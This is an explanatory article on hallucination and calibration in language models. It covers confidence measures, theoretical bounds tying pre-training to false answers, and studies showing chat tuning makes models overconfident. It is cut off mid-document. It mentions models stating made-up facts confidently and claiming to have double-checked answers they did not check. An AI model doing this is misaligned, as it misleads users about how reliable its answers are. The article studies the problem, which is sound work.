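# Hallucination and Hedging as Trained Behaviours: Does Training Favour Confident Answers Under Uncertainty?

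## Confidence, hedging and calibration: what the words mean and how they are measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. These models answer factual questions fluently, but some of their answers are false. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. Models also hedge, adding words such as "probably" or "I may be wrong". Both habits matter to readers because a confident tone is useful only if confident answers are right more often than doubtful ones.

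In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, the model answered 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Each answer was a bare date with no sign of doubt, so a user could detect the model's uncertainty only by asking again and getting a different date.

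Researchers use the word "hallucination" in slightly different ways. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same work for general readers, describes hallucinations in one place as plausible false statements and in another as untrue answers that a model gives confidently. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) count only confident errors as hallucinations. If the date is wrong, "it may have been 15 June, but I'm not sure" is an error by their definition but not a hallucination, because the reader has been warned that it may be wrong.

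### The stages of training

Most current models are trained in the same few stages. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 model family is a useful example because its developers published the data and intermediate versions from each stage. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this, followed by 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter run on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had no dedicated training in answering users.

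Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example requests. Preference training then moves it towards the answers that human or AI judges prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on the judges' choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimization, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as learning directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Finally, reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. A model that has gone through some or all of these later stages is called an instruction-tuned model or, informally, a chat model.

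Benchmarks are the standard tests on which developers compare models. They affect every stage of this sequence, though they are not a stage themselves. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes this point central to its explanation of hallucination.

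### Three kinds of confidence

Token confidence is the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made of $T$ tokens, it is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root to compare answers of different lengths. In a multiple-choice test, they can read the probability on the letter of the chosen option. Free answers are harder to measure because "1961" and "August 4, 1961" make the same claim about a birth year but split the probability between two wordings. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) avoid this problem in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* by drawing 20 further answers to the same question. Their confidence score is 1 minus the share of those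 answers that contradict the original. In the birthday case, which has only two further answers, each date would score 0 because the other two contradict it.

Stated confidence is a number or grade of certainty that the model gives when asked, such as "80%". The model generates it as text. It does not have to match the probabilities from which the model chose its answer, and training can change one without the other.

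The confidence of an answer's wording is how certain it sounds to a reader. Yona and her co-authors measure it as "decisiveness", the probability a reader would assign to a claim being true after seeing only the question and the response. Survey data make such figures less arbitrary. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its scale from a meta-analysis of the probabilities people attach to 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".

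An answer's token confidence, its stated confidence and the confidence its wording conveys can differ widely. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a multiple-choice question on which the model picks option C with a token confidence of 0.46, although the correct option is A. A person who reads the model's explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95. If the same model wrote "80%" when asked how sure it was, its stated confidence would be 0.80.

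Such gaps are common in measurements of real models. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. The models got between 16% and 29% right. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence on the same questions. On easier tests, the difference in calibration between the two signals was mostly small and neither was consistently better, so the result does not support a general rule. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated and token confidence question by question in 30 open models and found an average correlation of only 0.135. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that people's ratings of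 how assertive an answer sounded also correlated weakly with the model's internal certainty.

A claim that "models are overconfident" therefore means little until it names the kind of confidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and his co-authors borrow the usual example, a weather forecaster, from the statistician Dawid. She is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. For a model, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer.

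The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and six are right, all ten fall into one group with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the difference, 0.3.

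ECE has known weaknesses. The absolute value in the formula removes the sign, so an ECE of 0.3 can come from too much confidence or too little. Average confidence minus accuracy, here +0.3, shows which. The ECE value also depends on how one groups the answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer. If the model above had said 60% all ten times, its ECE would be exactly 0, but its confidence scores would not help a reader tell the four wrong answers from the six right ones.

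The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Suppose an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model states $q$. The expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, whose derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(q-p)$. The minimum is at $q = p$, so the model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

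Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its level. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to each of its six right answers and 85% to each of its four wrong ones. It discriminates perfectly, because a 90% cutoff would keep all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, but it is badly calibrated, because its answers at 85% are never right.

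| Confidence on ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

Researchers disagree about whether to prioritise calibration or discrimination, which AUROC measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount without changing its score. Yona and colleagues recommend prioritising discrimination. They simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71, close to values reported for factual questions. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers would also withhold 52% of its correct answers.

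The table suggests that the usefulness of a confidence figure depends largely on who uses it. An engineer with a stock of marked answers can correct the figures in the last row by treating 95% as certain and 85% as worthless. Relabelling can't make the figures in the middle row separate right answers from wrong ones, because that model gives every answer the same figure. Someone reading a single answer has no marked answers to compare it with, so they have to rely on the level of the figure itself.

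### Abstentions, hedges and comments on the answer

Models also express doubt without numbers. Abstention means declining to answer, as in "I don't know Adam Kalai's birthday", or asking for more context when the question is unclear. Kalai and his co-authors asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. All three made up an expansion, one of them a closed-end investment fund. A careful assistant would have asked which field the user had in mind.

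A hedge weakens a claim without withdrawing it. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a model writes that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The first claim is firm and the second is hedged, so any measure of hedging has to assess each claim separately. A model can err by hedging a claim to which it assigns a high probability, or by stating an uncertain one without a hedge. It can also commit itself to less by giving a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30".

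Meta-commentary is what a model says about its own answer or process, such as "I have double-checked this" or "this is based on my general knowledge and may be out of date". These remarks can raise or lower a reader's confidence. They are also claims that can be false, as when a model writes that it has checked a date but has not.

To compare this wording with accuracy, researchers must turn it into numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual ways: people assign a value to each expression, researchers derive the values from a small set of marked answers, or a second language model reads the phrase in context and scores it. It also warns that cautious phrasing may reflect a learned communication style more than the model's actual uncertainty. If a model ends every answer with "please verify this information",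 the phrase doesn't show which answers the model is less certain about.

### The question, and what would answer it

The question is whether training raises any of the three kinds of confidence more than it raises accuracy. Write $\bar c$ for average confidence of one kind and $a$ for accuracy on a fixed set of questions. For a given stage of training, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = (\bar c_{\text{after}} - \bar c_{\text{before}}) - (a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}})$$

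If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while token confidence rises from 52% to 75%, then $\Delta$ is 13 percentage points, and the model ends up overconfident even though it is more accurate. Stated confidence and wording each need their own $\Delta$. If the model was underconfident before training, a positive $\Delta$ may mean that its confidence has moved closer to its accuracy. The criticism that training makes models overconfident holds only where confidence also ends up above accuracy.

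Strong evidence in favour would be a comparison of the same model before and after a single training stage, on the same questions, with a gap that remains when the prompt changes. Stronger evidence would be an experiment that trains two copies of a model with different rewards and finds that rewarding confident-sounding or guessed answers widens the gap. Evidence against would be a $\Delta$ near or below zero, or a gap of the same size already present in the base model. Overconfidence in a finished chat model does not settle the question, because it may date from pre-training.

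TheTML method used to measure calibration can distort the result. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but kept a marking program that read only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy fell from about 80% to 14%. When they marked the same replies with a program that searched for the final answer, average accuracy was 76%. The first program would make any model look far more overconfident than it was. The definition of token confidence also matters. For one model on one task, they found an ECE of 0.891 using the raw probability of the chosen label, and 0.066 after rescaling the probabilities to cover only the valid labels. Earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the method of comparison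 can change which one comes out ahead, even when the answers stay the same.

Base and chat models are also hard to compare because they may need different prompts. A base model has had little practice in following instructions, so Zhang and colleagues showed theirs two worked examples to get a confidence score in the right format, while they told their instruction-tuned models which format to use. Any difference in stated confidence may therefore come partly from the prompts. A model that learns to decline hard questions will also look more accurate on those it still attempts, but less accurate overall on the many benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A fair comparison reports the share of questions attempted, the accuracy on those questions and the overall accuracy.

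Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who believe that post-training harms calibration, found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, though each report covers dozens of capability and safety tests. Olmo 3's developers did release the model as it stood after each training stage, so outsiders can compare its calibration before and after post-training.

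## Why pre-training links confidence to accuracy and still produces false answers

Every later stage of training starts from the probabilities that the base model learned in pre-training, so these are the baseline for measuring what later training changes. Theory and experiment both suggest that these probabilities track accuracy fairly well. A base model still writes false statements, and would do so even if all its training text were true. Both results come from the loss that pre-training minimises.

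### What cross-entropy rewards

That quantity is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually appeared. For a text $x$ from the training distribution $p$ and a model $\hat p$, it is

$$L(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

Suppose a phrase continues with "Paris" in 70% of training texts and with "Lyon" in the other 30%. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of $q$ has an expected loss of $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. The loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.76 at $q = 0.9$, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at $q = 0.7$, the actual frequency of "Paris" in the texts. This makes cross-entropy a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it scores how well the model predicts the next piece of text, whether or not that text is true.

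Real training stops well short of the best possible model, so the argument has to work for imperfect models too. Kalai and colleagues give a short one. Pick a threshold and let $T$ be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above it. Multiply all of those probabilities by a factor $s$, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. Up to a constant, the new loss is

$$L(s) = -p(T)\ln s + \ln\bigl(s\,\hat p(T) + 1 - \hat p(T)\bigr)$$

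Here $p(T)$ is the share of training text that falls in $T$, and $\hat p(T)$ is the share of the model's output that does. The slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$. If 70% of the model's output falls in $T$ but only 60% of the training text does, the slope is 0.1, and reducing $s$ to about 0.64 lowers the loss. Training that stopped with this gap would have missed an easy improvement, which disappears only when the two shares are equal. The size of the gap, $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, is the paper's measure of miscalibration.

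The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this sort of adjustment, which is plausible for a large network. A small $\delta$ is also fairly easy to achieve. A model that gives every text the same probability has a $\delta$ of 0 without having learned anything, and $\delta$ measures calibration at only one threshold, while ECE covers the whole range of confidence.

### From "Is it valid?" to false answers

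Showing that pre-training leads to errors is harder, because some models never make any. If the training text is free of errors, a model that copied its distribution perfectly would make none, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this would need a prohibitive amount of data. A model that always wrote "I don't know" or only repeated training documents would also make no errors, but they note that both are very poor models of language. Their proof covers models that fit the language well after seeing a finite sample of it, and it works by comparing writing with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and false.

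Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$, with only valid ones in the training data. Now build a test called "Is it valid?". Half of its items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and as false otherwise. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. The theorem is

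$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

On the left, $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that a text the model writes is false. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, and $\delta$ is the miscalibration from the rescaling argument, measured at the threshold $1/|E|$.

The proof considers the two mistakes the rule can make. If the rule accepts a falsehood, the model must give that falsehood a probability above $1/|E|$, but the falsehood makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's writing errors as to its test errors. If the rule rejects valid texts, the model gives some share of the training text a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Texts with such low probabilities must make up about the same share of a calibrated model's output. Valid texts can account for very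 little of that output, since there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the rest must be false.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is about 0.5%. If the rule misjudges 10% of the test items and $\delta$ is 2%, the model must give false answers at least 17% of the time.

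The bound lets researchers apply what they know about classification errors to text generation. Spelling follows patterns that a good model learns, so base models rarely misspell. Models can also make errors because they are poorly suited to a task, such as counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, partly because it receives tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted one. No pattern connects a name to a birthday, so even a better model could not work out a birthday that its training data never mentioned.

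### Facts that appear once

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues replace the abstract test error with a countable quantity, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The method estimates the chance that the next item in a sample will be new from the share of items that have appeared exactly once so far. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people who come up only once, the chance that the next mention concerns someone new is about 20%.

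Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on $N$ examples satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. Their plain-language version is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. That is slightly rounded. With a billion examples, 364 wrong dates and a $\delta$ of 0, the formula guarantees 18.9%. With a million examples it guarantees only 7.7%, because the third term is still large. The authors also construct a perfectly calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about 20% in the billion-example case, so for large samples the bound is close to the best one possible.

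The rate is a share of mentions, not people. In the example of 1,000 mentions, the other 800 could all be about Einstein. The theorem weights questions the same way, so it applies to a user who asks about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Someone who mostly asked about obscure people would see more errors.

Kalai and colleagues prove the result by considering a person whose birthday never appears in the training data. Nothing in the trained model can depend on that birthday, so the proof can treat the date as if it were picked at random after training. The "Is it valid?" rule then has an expected error of one half on that person, whatever probabilities the model has assigned.

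The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one right answer chosen at random and independently of the others, that there is only one way to write that answer, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect false training text, varied wordings and unfamiliar questions to increase errors. A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few errors. Authors cite books and articles repeatedly, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to poor recall by the model.

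The theorem could be too pessimistic because it assumes that facts are independent, when many real facts can be partly guessed from others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, relax the corresponding assumption in an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. They add a set of statements that the data makes plausible but neither confirms nor rules out. If a share $\gamma$ of the model's output within this set is true, the model produces $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ true new statements for every false one. That is one discovery per hallucination at $\gamma = 1/2$, while blind guesses at birthdays would produce one for every 364 hallucinations.

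They then trained models on materials science and genomics data, varying the share of facts that appeared only once. A larger share led to more correct discoveries, though the relationship weakened as calibration error grew. These results support the idea that once-only facts make a model more likely to produce new statements, but they do not test the error bound, because the experiment counted discoveries and not hallucinations.

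### Experiments on singletons and hallucination

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between singletons and errors directly. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then had it generate 10,000 records. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often training records repeated. As the singleton rate increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The slope of one half is compatible with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate.

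Next they fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. They also tried to make a model miscalibrated by repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training, with the singleton rate fixed at 27.65%. The smallest T5 model then hallucinated about 40% less, while its accuracy on prompted questions stayed about the same as before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly and hallucination stayed higher.

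The 40% figure calls for caution. In both GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of current chat models, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. The fine-tuning runs were also tiny compared with pre-training and used facts built to suit the theory. Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely corroborating their result, but the study's published version lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of the theory's two original authors. The direction of the effect is well supported in these settings, but its size in a large pre-training run is unknown. The 20% in the birthday example is an illustration, not a count from a real corpus.

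Deliberate miscalibration reduces hallucination only if it shifts probability from false statements to facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's framework but drop the requirement that the model be calibrated. They prove that a model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will still, with high probability, hallucinate. This is consistent with Miao and Kearns's experiment, in which repetition concentrated the model's output on facts in its training data. The framework counts anything the source of the training text could produce as a "fact", so the proof concerns departures from that source, whether or not the source is accurate.

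### Two senses of calibration

In these theorems, a text predictor is calibrated if text to which it assigns a probability above a threshold makes up the same share of its output as of the training text. Readers instead want a model's confidence to match how often its answers are right. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) notes a related difficulty, that language models output probabilities over their vocabulary, not over whether a statement is valid.

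The table shows how a model whose confidence matches its accuracy can still give a wrong date for a birthday that the training data never mentions, if the source text always states a date.

| Response to an unseen birthday | Calibrated as a predictor of text? | Confidence matches accuracy? | Share of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability on all 365 dates | Yes | Yes | 364 in 365 |
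| 90% on one arbitrary date | No | No | 364 in 365 |
| Always "I don't know" | No | No answer to score | None |

The model in the first row is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are nearly always wrong. Its user sees a single date and can't tell that the model gave it a probability of 0.3%. The model in the last row is clearly the better one to ask, even though it is no longer calibrated as a text predictor.

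Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that aligned models, meaning those trained further to be reliable assistants, "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". This follows from the bound: if $\mathrm{err}$ is 0 and the right-hand side would be 19% without $\delta$, then $\delta$ has to be at least 19%. They therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. A program that had a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

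Falsehoods in the training text are another reason a model's confidence can match the text but not the truth. If 70% of the texts on some subject repeat a myth, a calibrated text predictor will give the myth a probability of 70%. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume error-free text.

Even the calibration that readers want, a match between confidence and accuracy, does not measure hallucination. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that gives every answer 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0 if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible error if they are all right. Drift in a chat model's probabilities away from its training text is therefore a problem only if the model's confidence has also become a worse guide to whether its answers are right.

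### Calibration over meanings

Experiments can test whether pre-training produces this more useful calibration. Earlier work had mostly measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, where a single token is the whole answer, as in OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured it for free-text answers. For each question, they drew 50 answers from a model and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, and the model was scored as correct if that group's answer was right.

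The study ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used two sets of mathematics questions and two of factual questions, including SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard. Base models were well calibrated in nearly all the evaluations where they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. Less capable models were wrong more often, but their answers also varied more.

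Nakkiran and colleagues extend the rescaling argument from texts to meanings. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions for which its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by giving less probability to every wording of its most likely answer on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. But to make the adjustment, a model that writes one token at a time must estimate, before it starts, what answer it will give. They conjecture, with partial proofs, that base models should be calibrated where this estimate is easy to learn, and not necessarily elsewhere.

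Two of their results support it. First, base models became badly calibrated when they reasoned through mathematics problems before answering, a setting where the final answer is hard to foresee. Unexpectedly, they were underconfident. On school-level problems the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 attempts than its accuracy warranted. Second, the researchers trained small add-on networks to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. The model was better calibrated where this prediction was easier.

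A comparison within one model family suggests that calibration comes from the training objective. The researchers compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version that had supervised fine-tuning, and with that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimization. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both minimise cross-entropy, while direct preference optimization does not. The base and fine-tuned models were better calibrated, and the preference-optimized model was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one lineage, the main experiments used only four question sets, and the researchers did not test stated confidence.

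A model can be well calibrated in these experiments and still make many errors. You can see its confidence only if you draw 50 answers and count how often each one appears.

### What written text teaches about tone

A model could spare its readers that work by hedging when its answers are scattered. Whether pre-training teaches it this depends on when writers hedge in the training text. In the singleton theorem, the training text answers question $c$ with probability $\alpha_c$ and otherwise contains "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated learner that abstains at the same rate, $1-\alpha_c$, when asked for a birthday it has never seen, and otherwise picks a date at random.

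Suppose the training text gives a date 95% of the time and abstains otherwise. If a learner that matches this rate were asked about 1,000 unseen birthdays, it would abstain on 50 and guess on 950, and two or three of the guesses would be right. To avoid the errors, it would have to abstain on all 1,000, which would make it a worse predictor of the text. Adding abstentions to the training data therefore does not solve the problem, because the model learns how often authors decline to answer but does not learn which answers are missing from its own training.

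The theorem allows $\alpha_c$ to take any value between 0 and 1, and the paper does not estimate it for real text. It may be high for questions of fact, because people tend to write about what they know or have looked up. An obituary writer knows the date of birth and has no reason to hedge it, and people who don't know the date seldom publish a sentence saying so. A base model that imitates such text would state dates without hedging, including those it has made up.

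A model's wording is still likely to have some link to its probabilities. Historians write "probably" more often about disputed events than about settled ones, and a good text predictor will copy the habit. On subjects where writers are unsure, the model's answers may well vary too. But these hedges reflect the writers' doubt, so they would be missing where the writers were certain and the model had not seen the fact. Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments cannot show how strong the link is, because each prompt included five examples that fixed the style of the answer. A direct test would let base models answer each question several times in their own words, and compare how often they hedge when their answers agree and when they vary.

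Their work suggests that a base model often has the information it needs to hedge in the right places, since it can learn to predict how much its answers will vary before it writes one. Cross-entropy loss rewards the model for using that information to set the probabilities of its answers. It rewards the model for hedging in words only where the writers of the training text would have hedged too.

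## What happens to calibration between the base model and the chat model

The best-known evidence that a model loses calibration when it is trained for chat is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. The plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave to answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right, before and after the training that turned the model into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report for the claims that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt this calibration even when accuracy improves.

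The plots show only the probabilities the model assigned to answer letters, not its stated confidence or the wording of its free-form answers. They also cover only one model, and OpenAI did not release its weights, so outsiders could not repeat the test with other prompts or examine the versions between the base model and the chat model.

### Six open models in three conditions

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran a similar comparison on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used MMLU, a test with four options per question that covers 57 subjects. Earlier comparisons had changed the model's weights and the prompt format together. People normally use a chat model through a chat template, a fixed format that labels each part of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's. To separate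 the two effects, the researchers tested each base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% to 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% to 69.1% |
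| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% to 83.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% to 73.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% to 74.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% to 58.1% |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. On average, tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7, and the chat template raised ECE by another 2.7 points and accuracy by another 1.1.

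The increase in ECE varies widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 4B start from almost the same ECE, but the total increase is 5 points for the Llama model and 36 for the Gemma model. Turning a base model into an assistant therefore does not have to cause a large loss of calibration. In each family the smaller model loses more calibration than the larger one, but six models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of each developer's training recipe.

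The Gemma figure is close to the worst possible. The chat version gets 41.9% of the questions wrong, so if it were 100% sure of every answer it chose, its ECE would be 0.419, almost exactly the reported value. This reading assumes that the figures describe the chosen answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, but at 58.1% accuracy that method cannot give a Brier score above about 0.355, because the four probabilities sum to at most 1. The reported score is 0.416. If the figures do describe chosen answers, token confidence in Gemma 3 4B rose by at least 35 points more than accuracy did.

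The template may matter more when the model writes an answer instead of picking a lettered option. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The base version of Llama 3 8B made 18. The tuned version made 108 with a plain prompt and 637 with its chat template. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the effect, but in this model 529 of the 619 additional errors appeared only with the template. The plain-prompt comparison isn't perfectly matched, because only the base model's prompt included two worked examples.

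Some of the study's other figures conflict. In its main comparison, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls after tuning, but in its breakdown by dataset, accuracy rises on both datasets. The direction of the study's results is more trustworthy than their size.

### Confidence in answers labelled as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the template raises confidence because it marks the answer as the assistant's own. To test this, they showed each tuned model a question with an answer already filled in, either in the assistant's message or in the user's. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of "true" when the model had to judge the answer, a percentage, and a choice from seven grades between "very low" and "very high".

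All six models gave higher confidence to answers in the assistant's message on every measure. The researchers call this "ownership bias". It averaged 15.8 points for the probability of "true", 18.1 for the percentage and 26.8 for the verbal grades. For percentages, it was only 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B but 35.4 in Qwen3 30B. It also appeared on school mathematics problems, on questions about common misconceptions and on a version of MMLU without listed options. In GPT-5.2, a closed model, it was between 8 and 22 points.

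The label had this effect even on answers the model would not have chosen. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so three of every four answers labelled as the assistant's own were wrong. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to 198–315% when the answers were labelled as the assistant's, and 135–243% when they were labelled as the user's.

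If sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, had dominated here, the user's answers would have received the higher confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that a model treats an answer in its own message as a sign that it must have been confident enough to give it. The experiment does not test this explanation. Part of the gap could also come from a slight difference in wording, since one prompt uses "your answer" and the other "the answer".

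Moving the answer into the user's message is an easy way to get better-calibrated confidence estimates. On the verbal grades, it cut the tuned models' average ECE from 0.50 to 0.24, below the base models' 0.34. On the other two measures, it improved the tuned models' calibration, but they were still worse calibrated than the base models.

None of these tests can identify which training step worsened calibration, because comparing a base model with its released chat model measures the combined effect of all the later stages.

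### Separating the steps

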